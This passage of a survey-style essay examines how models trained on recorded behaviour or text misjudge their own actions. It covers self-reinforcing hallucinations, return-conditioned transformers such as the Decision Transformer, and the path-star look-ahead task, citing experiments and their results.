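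Training on its own games raised the share of games in which the model opened the lock only slightly, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A model trained only on random play opened it in 0.05 per cent of games, about as often as fifteen blind flips would. Nearly all the skill therefore came from the recorded games, and the model's own games mainly corrected its predictions.

Better expectations didn't lead to much better play. Once the ten fixed switches are right, the other five have 32 possible combinations. Flipping each of the five once covers six of those combinations, which gives a 19 per cent chance of opening the lock. That is not far above the model's success rate before and after the extra training. A player who kept going after each failure could try all 32 combinations in 31 flips, given enough turns.

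Such a search requires knowing that the lock may still be shut, but that knowledge alone is not enough. The experiment is good evidence that training a model on its own actions corrects its forecasts of what those actions will achieve, at least in a game designed to produce the delusion. It is weak evidence about planning, because it didn't test whether the model chose early flips to set up later ones.

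### Mistaking a symptom for a cause

An imitator can also go wrong before it has taken any action. For example, a driver might brake when a pedestrian steps into the road, in a car where a dashboard light comes on whenever he presses the brake. A learner trained on recordings of his driving may learn to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts continued braking almost perfectly. When that learner drives by itself, it doesn't start braking for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after it brakes. In 2019, Pim de Haan and colleagues used the term "causal confusion" for this kind of error, in which the learner uses an effect of the expert's action as its cue to act.

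The pedestrian was visible in the recordings, so the learner could have found the right rule, and an expert who labelled a few of the learner's own drives would soon expose the wrong one. In the prize game, the records omitted the prize's location, so even a learner that made the best possible use of them would be deluded when it acted. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusions they describe are unrelated to the observational confounding that other researchers had studied.

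The vocabulary isn't consistent, though. Shao (2025), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, writes that confounders (hidden factors that influence both an action and its outcome) can "causally confuse" an imitator. His example is airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a learner that doesn't know when the holidays are may conclude that raising prices raises sales. The holiday plays the same role as the prize's location, so this example is much closer to the prize game than to the dashboard light.

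Shao's thesis also shows what kind of assumption could make recordings usable. If fuel costs affect ticket sales only by changing ticket prices, then the changes in sales that follow fuel-driven price changes reveal the real effect of price. Statisticians call fuel cost an instrumental variable in this case. The method works on fixed records, but only if somebody correctly identifies such a variable, and it's hard to think of one for text from the web.

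### False statements by language models

In text, the hidden factor is whatever the writer knew, felt or intended. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, somebody asks a language model who wrote a research paper, and the model is unsure and picks "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so once "Maxwell" is in the context, the model assigns a higher probability to Maxwell being the author, and its next sentences build on that. Ortega and colleagues invented a dialogue in which a fast-food assistant tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then offers cheeseburgers again. Neither paper tested the idea on a real language model.

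The delusion can't explain a model's first false statement, because the model hasn't yet read any of its own output. It could only affect what the model says afterward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked to give a date only if it knew it, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper traces such errors to training objectives that would produce them even if the training data contained no errors, and its analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction.

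Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied that second stage in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time, before any working out. ChatGPT was right on about 40 per cent of the questions and GPT-4 on about 17 per cent. Whenever they were wrong, they then justified the answer. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 wasn't prime, then gave the incorrect factorisation 13 × 745.

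The researchers then put the false claims to the same models in new sessions, asking for instance whether 13 divides 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent. So the models often had the knowledge to avoid the second mistake and made it anyway, with the first mistake in their context. (These scores count only false claims, so a general leaning toward "no" would inflate them. It can't be the whole explanation, because on the flight and senator questions the wrong answer was "yes".)

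We would expect this if a model treated its own guess as a statement from somebody who knew the answer. A person who writes that a number isn't prime usually has a factor in mind, so the model supplies one. But the model might only be following the usual form, in which a justification comes after an answer, without assigning a higher probability to the answer being true. The researchers' explanation, that training makes models continue consistently with their context, fits both possibilities.

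Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10 per cent on primes and 30 per cent on flights. A model that works out the answer first doesn't have to guess and then justify the guess. But about 95 per cent of the remaining wrong answers contained a claim that the model could recognize as false when asked about it separately. In one, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then used the invented one in its route.

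Other results fit the delusion less well. If a model treats its own words as those of a knowledgeable writer, it should correct errors in them about as often as it corrects errors in other people's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave an error standing in their own output but correct the identical error when it comes from outside. The rate of this "blind spot" averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer. The paper links it to training data in which writers seldom correct themselves. Forcing the model to write a word that signals second thoughts reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent on average, so the models evidently could correct themselves but rarely started to.

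*Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends having a model check its work in a new session for this reason, though it doesn't measure the blind spot. It also cites a finding that models asked to correct themselves sometimes change right answers to wrong ones, which too much trust in their own words wouldn't cause.

Confident errors can also come directly from the training data. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a delusion as a wrong answer that a model gives with more confidence than its average correct answer, whether or not it has read its own output. Between 21 and 78 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's errors on trivia questions were delusions, depending on the measure of confidence. In experiments with questions about fictional entities, the training data contained an average of 27 similar questions with the same wrong answer for each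 delusion. Removing these similar questions cut the share of answers that were delusions from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent.

Asking again in a fresh session helps to tell these causes apart. An error the model learned from its data will tend to come back, while an error that depends on the model's earlier words should often disappear, as most of GPT-4's invented factors and flights did. Disappearance doesn't prove that the model mistook its own guess for evidence, since an error caused by the blind spot would disappear too.

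### Agents that misread their own history

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which language models that operate software act against their instructions, their own history or what is on the screen. In one case, an agent had to notify several colleagues about their passwords in a simulated company's chat program. After notifying Mike Chen, it issued a badly formed command to open the chat with Mark Johnson, so the chat with Mike stayed on the screen. The agent carried on as though the switch had worked and sent Mark's password information to Mike.

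An auto-suggestive delusion could lead an agent to assume that a faulty click worked. In records of competent people using chat programs, a click on a colleague's name is nearly always followed by that colleague's chat, because they know where to click. An agent trained on such records would therefore expect the chat to open even when it clicked wrongly. But the screen showed that the chat hadn't opened, and a model that weighed this observation properly would have noticed, unless it was very confident that the click had worked. The agent might also have overlooked a small change on a crowded page. *MIRAGE-Bench* attributes the faulty click to a lack of knowledge about web pages and lists assumed success among the errors that recur across agents, but it doesn't test what causes the assumption.

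Its method would suit such a test. The researchers freeze an agent's history just before a risky step, ask the model for the next action, and have a second model judge whether that action fits the history. One could make two copies of the same history, one labelling a click as the agent's own and the other labelling it as that of a colleague who knows the program well. The colleague's click is better evidence that the step will succeed, so equal confidence in both versions would suggest the delusion.

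## Can a model plan by predicting what a high-scoring player would do?

A return-conditioned model learns to predict moves from fixed records of scored games. It can learn from bad games as well as good ones, because a user can then ask it for the moves that go with a high score. Such a model can pick up a key that will only be useful two rooms later. Whether that counts as planning depends on where the information about later steps comes from.

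The idea began as a reversal of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which many methods estimate the reward that will follow an action in a given situation. In 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber and others proposed upside-down reinforcement learning, in which the network takes the desired reward as part of its input and outputs an action. Those early systems collected new data as they learned. By 2021, researchers were training transformers in a similar way on previously recorded data alone.

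### From a target score to an action

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, write each recorded run as one sequence, with three entries for every step t:

$$\dots, \hat R_t, s_t, a_t, \dots$$

Here s is the situation at each step, a is the action, and R̂ is the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the run. A program can fill in the return-to-go only after the run ends, because it depends on later rewards. Suppose a walker trying to reach a goal receives a reward of −1 for each step. If he wanders for seven steps before he arrives, his record has −7 in front of the first step, −6 in front of the second, and so on.

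During training, the transformer reads a stretch of the sequence and predicts each action from everything before it. For discrete actions, such as the buttons on a game controller, the loss is the usual one for next-token prediction. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. Only the actions count toward the loss, because Chen and colleagues found no benefit from also predicting the situations and returns. This is teacher forcing, as in a language model's pretraining.

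To use the model, a user starts a new sequence with a target return and the current situation. The model outputs an action, and a program carries it out, subtracts the reward from the target, and adds the new target and situation to the sequence. If the walker's target is −3 and his first step has a reward of −1, the next target is −2.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with random walks on a small map, a few of which happened to take a short way to the goal. At each point, the model generates the highest return it can and then the matching action, and this produces the shortest routes. In larger tests, the score the model achieved usually rose and fell with the score requested. On the Atari game Seaquest, it even helped to request a higher score than any in the recordings.

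### Searching through predicted futures

The Decision Transformer chooses an action directly from the target, without comparing the results of different actions. The Trajectory Transformer, introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021), does compare them. Like the Decision Transformer, it learns from recorded runs by teacher forcing, but it predicts every entry, including the next situation, the reward and the reward-to-go. It can therefore continue a run by itself, generating both the actions and the environment's responses.

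A search program uses these predictions to look ahead and choose an action. It keeps a fixed number of partial futures, extends each with steps that are probable under the model, and drops the worst. Language software has long used this procedure, called beam search, to find probable sentences. Here the program ranks the futures by the reward collected so far plus the predicted reward-to-go. It carries out the first action of the best future, observes what happens, and searches again.

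The predictions have to stay accurate for many steps. On a simulated humanoid robot, a standard model that predicted one step at a time went wrong after a few dozen steps, while the Trajectory Transformer's forecasts still looked like real runs after 100. But its search can take several seconds to choose one action, which is too long for most physical machines.

The predicted reward-to-go is flawed because it estimates the reward that the recorded players went on to collect, and the search program would often do better than they did. Janner and colleagues know this and use the figure only as a rough guide.

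### A reweighted copy of the data

Bayes' rule gives the exact policy that a return-conditioned model learns if it has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write it as

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

where g is the requested return and β(a | s) is how often the recorded players chose action a in situation s. P(g | s, a) is the share of those players who ended up with a return of g. The denominator is the same for every action, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model therefore copies the recorded players, but with more weight on the actions that more often led to the requested return.

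Popular actions keep an advantage in these predictions even if they are bad. Suppose 1 per cent of the recorded players chose an action that wins 99 per cent of the time, and the rest chose an action that wins 1 per cent of the time. The two actions are equally common among the recorded winners (0.01 × 0.99 against 0.99 × 0.01), so a model conditioned on winning picks the good action only half the time. Conditioning on a different return doesn't help, because the only other return is a loss.

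P(g | s, a) also depends on more than the action. It includes whatever luck followed and whatever the recorded players did next.

### Winning by luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a game with a single move and three options. One option always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time and otherwise loses 6, so it averages −2.5. The third is also a gamble that loses on average, and it never pays exactly 1. The recorded players chose each option a third of the time.

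If we ask the model for a return of 1, the matching records come from everybody who took the sure payment and half of those who took the gamble that can pay 1. The model therefore takes the sure payment two-thirds of the time and gambles the rest. Its average result is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or −0.17. More data wouldn't help, because the model already correctly describes the players who got a return of 1, and those players don't include the gamblers who lost.

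Asking for slightly too much reward can do far more damage. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.99, while another gives 1 with a probability of 1 per cent and 0 otherwise. A model asked for 1 always takes the second action, because the first never gives exactly 1. It gets 0.01 on average. Asking for 0.99 would solve the problem, but the user would have to know that.

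Search doesn't automatically avoid this error. The Trajectory Transformer ranks whole futures, and each future includes the environment's responses, so a lucky response can make a bad gamble look good.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model can consistently achieve a target only if knowing that a run met the target gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the player's actions. In the gambling game, "scored 1" fails this test because it reveals that the gamble succeeded. The average score of everyone who made the same choice passes the test.

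Their method, ESPER, uses such averages as targets. One network sorts the recorded runs into groups, and training penalises that network if the group label helps another network predict the environment's next response. Each run then gets its group's average return in place of its own. In the gambling game, the groups would ideally match the three choices, and only the sure payment has an average return of 1.

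The researchers tested this on three games in which a perfect player averages 1:

| Game | Return-conditioned model | ESPER | Value-based method (CQL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Return conditioning did beat the value-based method at Connect Four, so chance doesn't always make it fail. But as Paster and colleagues point out, most standard tests are deterministic or nearly so, so a sequence of actions that worked once will usually work again.

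### Joining good parts of different runs

Even when luck plays no part, a model can miss a good plan if no single recorded player carried out all of it. Suppose we have records of three hikers. One walks from the car park to a bridge, then into a bog, and scores 0. Another starts in a village, crosses the same bridge, climbs to the summit and scores 1. The third walks from the car park to a viewpoint and scores 0.5. The best route from the car park goes over the bridge to the summit, but none of the hikers took it.

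A return-conditioned model that starts at the car park and is asked for a return of 0.5 goes to the viewpoint. If it is asked for a return of 1, no record from the car park matches, so its action depends on how its training happens to generalise. The missing ability is what researchers call trajectory stitching, which means combining parts of different records into a new route.

Value-based methods can stitch because they use dynamic programming, which works backward from the end one step at a time. If the summit is worth 1, the bridge is also worth 1, because somebody reached the summit from it. The step from the car park to the bridge is therefore worth 1 too, although the only hiker who took it ended up in a bog. Brandfonbrener and colleagues report that return conditioning can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data.

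They also prove a guarantee for the cases in which it works. Suppose a run has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and let f(s₁) be the return requested at the start. Let J be the return the model actually gets on average. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

under three conditions. At least a share α of the recorded runs from each starting point must have achieved the requested return. Every action must have one normal result, with a probability of at most ε that something else happens. And the target must fall by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer. The result also assumes unlimited data and a network that can fit it exactly. If ε is zero and the user requests the best achievable return, the model plays optimally.

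With H = 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, meaning one run in ten achieved the requested return, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one run in a hundred achieved it, the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. For a request of 1 from the car park, α is zero, so the bound gives no guarantee there either.

The share α can be tiny even in a simple game without chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one with H steps in which a return-conditioned model needs on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded runs to learn the better opening move, or about ten billion runs for 20 steps. It needs so many because it learns from the total score of a run, and runs that get every step right are rare. Dynamic programming needs far fewer, because it only requires each useful step to appear somewhere in the data.

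### Playing as if a worse player will take over

A model conditioned on winning can also avoid a strong opening because the recorded players usually failed to win from it. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses its current action as if it would later act like the average player in the data.

In their example, a player lays three cards in sequence, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds score 1. Opening with a heart gives a 50% chance of scoring 1, whatever the next two cards are. All other sequences score 0. The best plan is therefore to play three diamonds.

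Suppose the recorded players chose every card at random. Those who opened with a diamond laid two more diamonds only a quarter of the time, so they won a quarter of their games, while those who opened with a heart won half. The probability that a winner opened with a diamond is therefore

$$P(\diamondsuit \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

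A model conditioned on winning opens with a diamond one time in three. After that opening it never lays a heart, because no winner in the data did. It would win every game it opened with a diamond. It still opens with a heart more often, because the random players who opened with a diamond usually lost through a later play.

The model improves if it repeatedly plays games and trains to predict only the ones it wins. An opening diamond now always leads to a win and an opening heart leads to one half the time, so each round of training doubles the odds of opening with a diamond. The probability of that opening rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and then 4/5, and the share of games won rises from 2/3 to 3/4, 5/6 and then 9/10.

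The failure in the three-card example depends partly on chance. If an opening heart always scored exactly 0.5, a model asked for a score of 1 would open with a diamond every time. Grouping games by all three cards, in the manner of ESPER, would also fix the problem. So incoherence is most likely to cause trouble where a safe option sometimes gets the top score by luck and a better option needs several good moves in a row.

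Real records also mix players of different strengths. Suppose that early in a chess game, grandmasters sometimes give up their queen as part of a winning attack, and beginners sometimes lose theirs by mistake. If most such games come from beginners, losing the queen is mainly evidence that a beginner is playing. A model that predicts a high-scoring player's moves would then tend to avoid giving up the queen, even if it could carry out the attack.

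### What retraining guarantees

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to optimal play under certain assumptions. The game must have a fixed starting situation and a finite number of steps, situations and actions. The only reward must be a win or a loss, and it must depend only on the last situation and action. The original policy must give every action some probability in every situation, because retraining can't make an action more likely if it never occurs. Each round must also reproduce the winners' behaviour exactly, which would take unlimited games and a perfect fit.

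Convergence can be slow. At the last move of a game, each round multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by the ratio of their chances of winning. If one wins 51 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, the odds in favour of the better action take about 35 rounds to double.

The paper measures incoherence as the gap between the policy conditioned on winning and the unconditioned policy, summed over all situations. If the gap is zero, requesting a win changes nothing because the model already plays to win. The theorem implies that the gap shrinks to zero in the limit, but it doesn't have to shrink in every round.

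Douglas and colleagues tested the method on tic-tac-toe with a small transformer. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and let it play against an opponent that moved at random. They then trained it on 10,000 of its own games and repeated the process. They averaged the results over four repetitions, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
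|---|---|---|---|
| Score when playing first | 0.7125 | 0.8225 | 0.8325 |
| Score when playing second | 0.6150 | 0.6775 | 0.6825 |
| Incoherence when playing first | 4.48 | 4.05 | 4.63 |
| Incoherence when playing second | 6.06 | 5.20 | 5.68 |

The scores rose, although a perfect player would score close to 1 against a random opponent. Incoherence fell after one round and then rose again, ending above its starting level for the first player. This is compatible with the theorem, but it means the experiment doesn't show that better coherence caused the better play. The list of all possible games also differs from the games a random opponent produces, so part of the gain could come from learning how this opponent behaves.

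The paper suggests that incoherence might help explain why language models need careful prompts to perform well, since a prompt can indicate how competent the writer is. It leaves tests on full-scale language models to future work.

### Results on standard tests

The usual comparison is with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the value-based method that ESPER was also compared with. Like other value-based methods, CQL estimates how much reward each action will lead to. It keeps its estimates low to avoid overrating actions that rarely appear in the data. The table gives average scores, where 0 is random play and 100 is the level of an expert on the robot tasks or a professional player on the Atari games.

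| Task | Plain behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots running, as reported by Chen and colleagues | 46.4 | 74.7 | 63.9 |
| The same tasks, as reported by Janner and colleagues | 47.7 | 74.7 | 77.6 |
| AntMaze, a four-legged robot in mazes | 10.9 | 11.8 | 44.9 |
| Atari: Breakout | 138.9 | 267.5 | 211.1 |
| Atari: Qbert | 17.3 | 15.4 | 104.2 |

On the running tasks, the Decision Transformer clearly beats CQL in one paper and slightly trails it in the other. The two papers give it the same score but use different figures for CQL. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that small implementation choices can determine whether a reinforcement-learning algorithm converges at all, so a lead of this size is weak evidence that one method is better. The better version of the Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9, level with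 CQL.

The methods differ more clearly in the mazes, where a robot gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, and solving the task means joining parts of runs that earned nothing. The Decision Transformer scored zero in the medium and large mazes. The Trajectory Transformer averaged 84.0 over all the mazes when its search used values learned by dynamic programming instead of the recorded players' reward-to-go. The method that supplied those values averaged 63.2 by itself, so both the search and the values helped.

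Value-based methods have their own weakness, which is distant rewards. When Chen and colleagues held back all reward until the last step of a run, CQL's score on one running task fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's went from 107.6 to 107.3.

A transformer isn't always necessary. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) found that a two-layer network that sees only the current situation and the desired outcome performed about as well as transformers and value-based methods in each of their groups of tasks. The network was comparatively weak on data from random play. Chen and colleagues found that earlier steps mattered a great deal on Atari, where a Decision Transformer's score on Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5 when it saw only one step. They suggest that the earlier steps help the model identify which player's behaviour it is continuing.

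The simple network even beat the value-based methods in the mazes where the Decision Transformer scored zero. Emmons and colleagues gave it the location of the goal instead of a target return. Training can then treat any place a recorded robot visited as the goal, so the network learns how to reach the places along a run even if that run earned no reward. This requires knowing that the reward depends on location. The result also shows that a method that fails to stitch can still do well in practice if its training makes better use of each run.

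In their simulated kitchen tests, a network's error on recordings it hadn't seen was only loosely related to how well it performed the tasks, so prediction error can be a misleading way to judge an actor. All these scores date from 2021 and 2022, so they are better evidence about which tasks suit return conditioning than about which method is best today.

### Who does the planning, and when

Chen and colleagues' key-and-door test lets us trace where the look-ahead happens. An agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and reaches a room with a door. It gets a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. After training on 10,000 runs of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent for CQL and 1.6 per cent for plain cloning.

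But cloning only the successful runs worked just as well, at 95.1 per cent. The player picks up the key in every successful run, so a model that copies those runs learns to pick it up without working out what it is for. The program that added up the rewards after each run connected the key with the door by attaching the final result to every earlier step. The trained model uses that connection when it acts and doesn't have to compare possible futures.

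Selecting good runs and copying them explains much of the Decision Transformer's performance elsewhere too. On the robot tasks, cloning the best 10 per cent of the data scored about the same on average. On Atari, with only 1 per cent of the available data, cloning the best part did much worse, so the Decision Transformer must also have learned something useful from the poor runs.

The network may compute more than this procedure requires. When Chen and colleagues trained a version to predict returns as well, its estimate of success changed as events happened, and its attention concentrated on steps such as picking up the key. This is evidence that the network represents how an event affects the final result, but not that it compares the results of several possible actions before picking one.

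In *Control Transformer* (Lawson and Qureshi, 2022), a separate program plans in advance. This conventional planner scatters points through a simulated maze, connects pairs with a clear path between them, and finds the shortest route to a goal. A simple controller moves a robot along the route while the researchers record what the robot can see around it. After training on these recordings, the transformer can guide the robot through new mazes without a map or a planner. If the robot gets stuck during trial runs, the planner takes over, and the recording of the planner's intervention becomes training data, much as in DAgger. The robot's skill at long routes comes largely from plans that the planner made before the transformer was trained, though the transformer has to adapt them to new walls.

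The Trajectory Transformer's search program plans while the system is acting, whereas the retraining method of Douglas and colleagues spreads planning over the training rounds. In the three-card game, the model plays the second and third cards perfectly after one round of conditioning, and opening with a diamond starts to raise the score only after that. Dynamic programming follows the same backward order. Here, information about later moves reaches earlier ones through the model's own games.

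A model can also get that information without a closed loop. A value-based method could learn to lay three diamonds from the random games alone, because every player who did so in those games won. The games contained everything the model needed to open well, but conditioning on winning meant averaging over the players' later moves instead of picking out the best ones.

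## Can next-token training fail to teach look-ahead?

Weak players and luck can mislead a model that learns from recorded games. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task with neither, in which every training example ends with a complete correct answer. Only one step of the answer requires look-ahead, and at that step the models they trained by next-token prediction did no better than guessing.

### One choice followed by copying

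A path-star graph has a start node in the middle and several arms leading away from it. A model reads the graph as a list of edges in random order, followed by the start node and the node at the end of one arm. It then has to write the path between them. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
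- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model might read the edges in the order 2→7, 4→5, 9→1, 4→8, 10→6, 1→3, 8→2, 5→10, 4→9. If asked for the path from 4 to 7, it should write 4 8 2 7. The numbers are arbitrary labels, reassigned for each graph.

Only the 8 requires look-ahead. Three edges leave the start node, leading to 9, 8 and 5, and nothing about those nodes shows which one leads to 7. The simplest solution is to work backward from 7. The edge ending in 7 begins with 2, and the edge ending in 2 begins with 8. Once the 8 is in place, as it always is in training because of teacher forcing, the model can find each later node by looking up the edge that begins with the node before it, without considering the target.

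Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was stopping at his trainer's involuntary cues. They argue that the cheat deprives the model of training signal. The 2 and the 7 in the answer could have helped teach the model how an arm fits together. But the lookup is easy to learn, and once the model has learned it, the loss on those nodes is close to zero, which leaves the model only the 8 to learn from.

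To see why one node might be too little, suppose that tracing an arm takes l steps, and that at each step the network could use any of |C| simple operations. For example, one operation finds a node in the list and returns the token just before it, and another returns the token two places before it. There are |C|^l combinations, or 100,000 for ten operations and five steps. A single wrong operation leads to an arbitrary place in the list, so getting the other four right does not lower the loss. If every node on the path had its own training signal, the network could find the operations one at a time, with at most 50 to try.

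This count treats the steps as unrelated, but in the path-star task, tracing an arm repeats the same operation. A network that tends to reuse the same operation would therefore have only ten candidates to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan list this among the exceptions to their argument and expect other tasks to lack such a regularity.

### Accuracy at the level of guessing

For each graph shape, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training examples and tested on new graphs of the same shape, so unfamiliar sizes can't explain a failure. They trained a small transformer from scratch, a large GPT-2 already trained on web text, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The table gives GPT-2's results in per cent. Arm lengths include the start node.

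| | 2 arms of 5 | 2 arms of 20 | 5 arms of 5 | 10 arms of 5 | 20 arms of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct, normal order | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Follows an arm picked at random | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Whole path correct, reverse order | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Whole path correct, trained without the true prefix | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
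| First node correct, trained on that node alone | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |

With d arms, accuracy in normal order is about 1/d, the same as picking an arm at random and following it correctly. The other two networks had similar accuracy. With 20 arms, the models had trouble fitting even the training data. One test for the cheat gave the model a random neighbour of the start node and let it continue. The model followed that arm to the end almost every time, whether or not the arm led to the target. Compounding errors play almost no part in the failure, since a model given the right first node stayed accurate on arms of 40 nodes.

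When the answer is 7 2 8 4, every step is a lookup, because each node has only one edge leading into it. Success in this order shows that the networks can learn to trace an arm backward if the training text includes each step.

To remove the cheat, the researchers trained the models without the true prefix. They replaced the answer so far with identical blank tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph and the question. GPT-2 then solved several of the graphs, and it learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as one would expect if it was working back from the target. But the small transformer solved only the easiest graph and Mamba solved none, so without the cheat, the task is often too hard to learn.

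The same blank-token training also helped a small transformer learn three-digit addition from fewer examples than the normal order needed. Writing the sum backward helped slightly more. The leading digits of a sum depend on carries from later digits, so addition involves some look-ahead, though it is harder to say what the cheat would be.

### When the edges stay in order

Frydenlund repeated the experiment with small transformers trained from scratch on ten times as many graphs. Early runs had succeeded or failed seemingly at random, so he ran 11 trials of every setting and counted a trial as a success if the model got at least 95 per cent of paths right. The table gives the percentage of successful trials on graphs with arms of five nodes.

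| Order of the edges | Position of the question | Answer | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | After the graph | Whole path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled | After the graph | Path in reverse | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shuffled | After the graph | First node only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each arm in order | After the graph | Whole path | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Each arm in order | Before the graph | Whole path | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
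| Shuffled | Before the graph | Whole path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models failed even when the answer was only the first node, which left them no way to cheat. Bachmann and Nagarajan had obtained the same result and took it as support for their account, in which the cheat does harm only by leaving the first node as the sole source of training signal. But the result leaves open why two million examples of the correct first node weren't enough.

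The trials with ordered arms suggest that the failure comes from how the model reads the graph. The models in those trials trained with ordinary teacher forcing and could have used the cheat to get every later node. They still learned to choose the right first node in every trial when the question came first. Teacher forcing and the cheat are therefore not enough to cause the failure.

Shuffled edges are hard for a language model because each position can draw only on earlier positions. If 8→2 comes before 2→7 in the list, the network can connect them by looking back from the later edge to the earlier one. The reverse order requires passing the information along differently, so the network needs a separate rule for each case. Frydenlund proved that a transformer of this kind can represent a solution for shuffled edges, though a complicated one. Putting the question first helps because the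 network then has the target available as it processes the edges.

The perfect scores for ordered arms overstate what those models learned. If each arm's edges are listed together and in order, the correct first node is always the same number of places before the target, so the model can find it by looking back that far without following any edges. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) removed this shortcut by keeping each arm's edges in order but mixing them with those of other arms. Some models still learned the task, so the one-way flow of information does account for part of the difficulty.

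Memorization accounts for another part of the failure. With 100 possible labels, even a graph with two arms of five nodes allows about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations of graph and question, so two million examples contain many accidental patterns that a network can memorize. Frydenlund added copies of the same graph with a different target, which made those patterns useless. A network in which every position has access to every other then solved shuffled graphs with two, three and five arms in all trials, and with four arms in 91 per cent of trials. Ordinary left-to-right models memorized less but still never solved shuffled graphs.

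### Too much help

The 2025 paper finally got left-to-right models to learn the task with shuffled edges. Frydenlund generated new graphs throughout training, so there was nothing to memorize, and put the question first. That alone did not help, even with nine nodes. Then he tried several changes, each of which worked for small graphs:

- hiding some of the true earlier nodes in the answer, or replacing them with random ones
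- naming any node on the arm in the question, instead of always the last one
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on graphs whose arms branch, and testing on ordinary path-stars
- training the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the answer above the others, with nearer nodes ranked higher

Frydenlund explains all of them as giving the model easier versions of the same problem. If the question names 2 instead of 7, the model has to trace only one edge back to find 8. Once it has learned that, it needs one more step for 7. Shorter arms have the same effect. A fixed length and a fixed target remove these intermediate cases. He calls the original design "adulterated" supervision because its extra information lets the model predict most of the training targets by solving a much simpler task.

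Naming a different node or mixing lengths leaves the cheat fully available. So the successes contradict the claim that next-token prediction can't teach this task, and suggest that the cheat matters less than the lack of intermediate cases.

These successes are fragile, though. When Frydenlund had the model name any node on the arm under conditions closer to the original experiment, it worked in only 3 of 20 trials, and other researchers who had tried this reported failure. Every method stopped working as he increased the number or length of the arms, and his largest tests had five arms or 15 nodes per arm.

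Frydenlund also questions whether the difficulty has much to do with planning. In one experiment, the model first had to write out the first and last node of every arm in pairs. It learned to name the right first node of a pair but usually couldn't supply its partner, even though no choice between arms remained. Only 4 of 80 trials succeeded at the full task. He concludes that the hard part is rebuilding the arms from scattered edges. This describes the experiment fairly, but rebuilding the arms is part of planning, since a model has to work out that node 8 leads to node 7 before it can choose 8 for that reason.

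### Predicting several tokens at once

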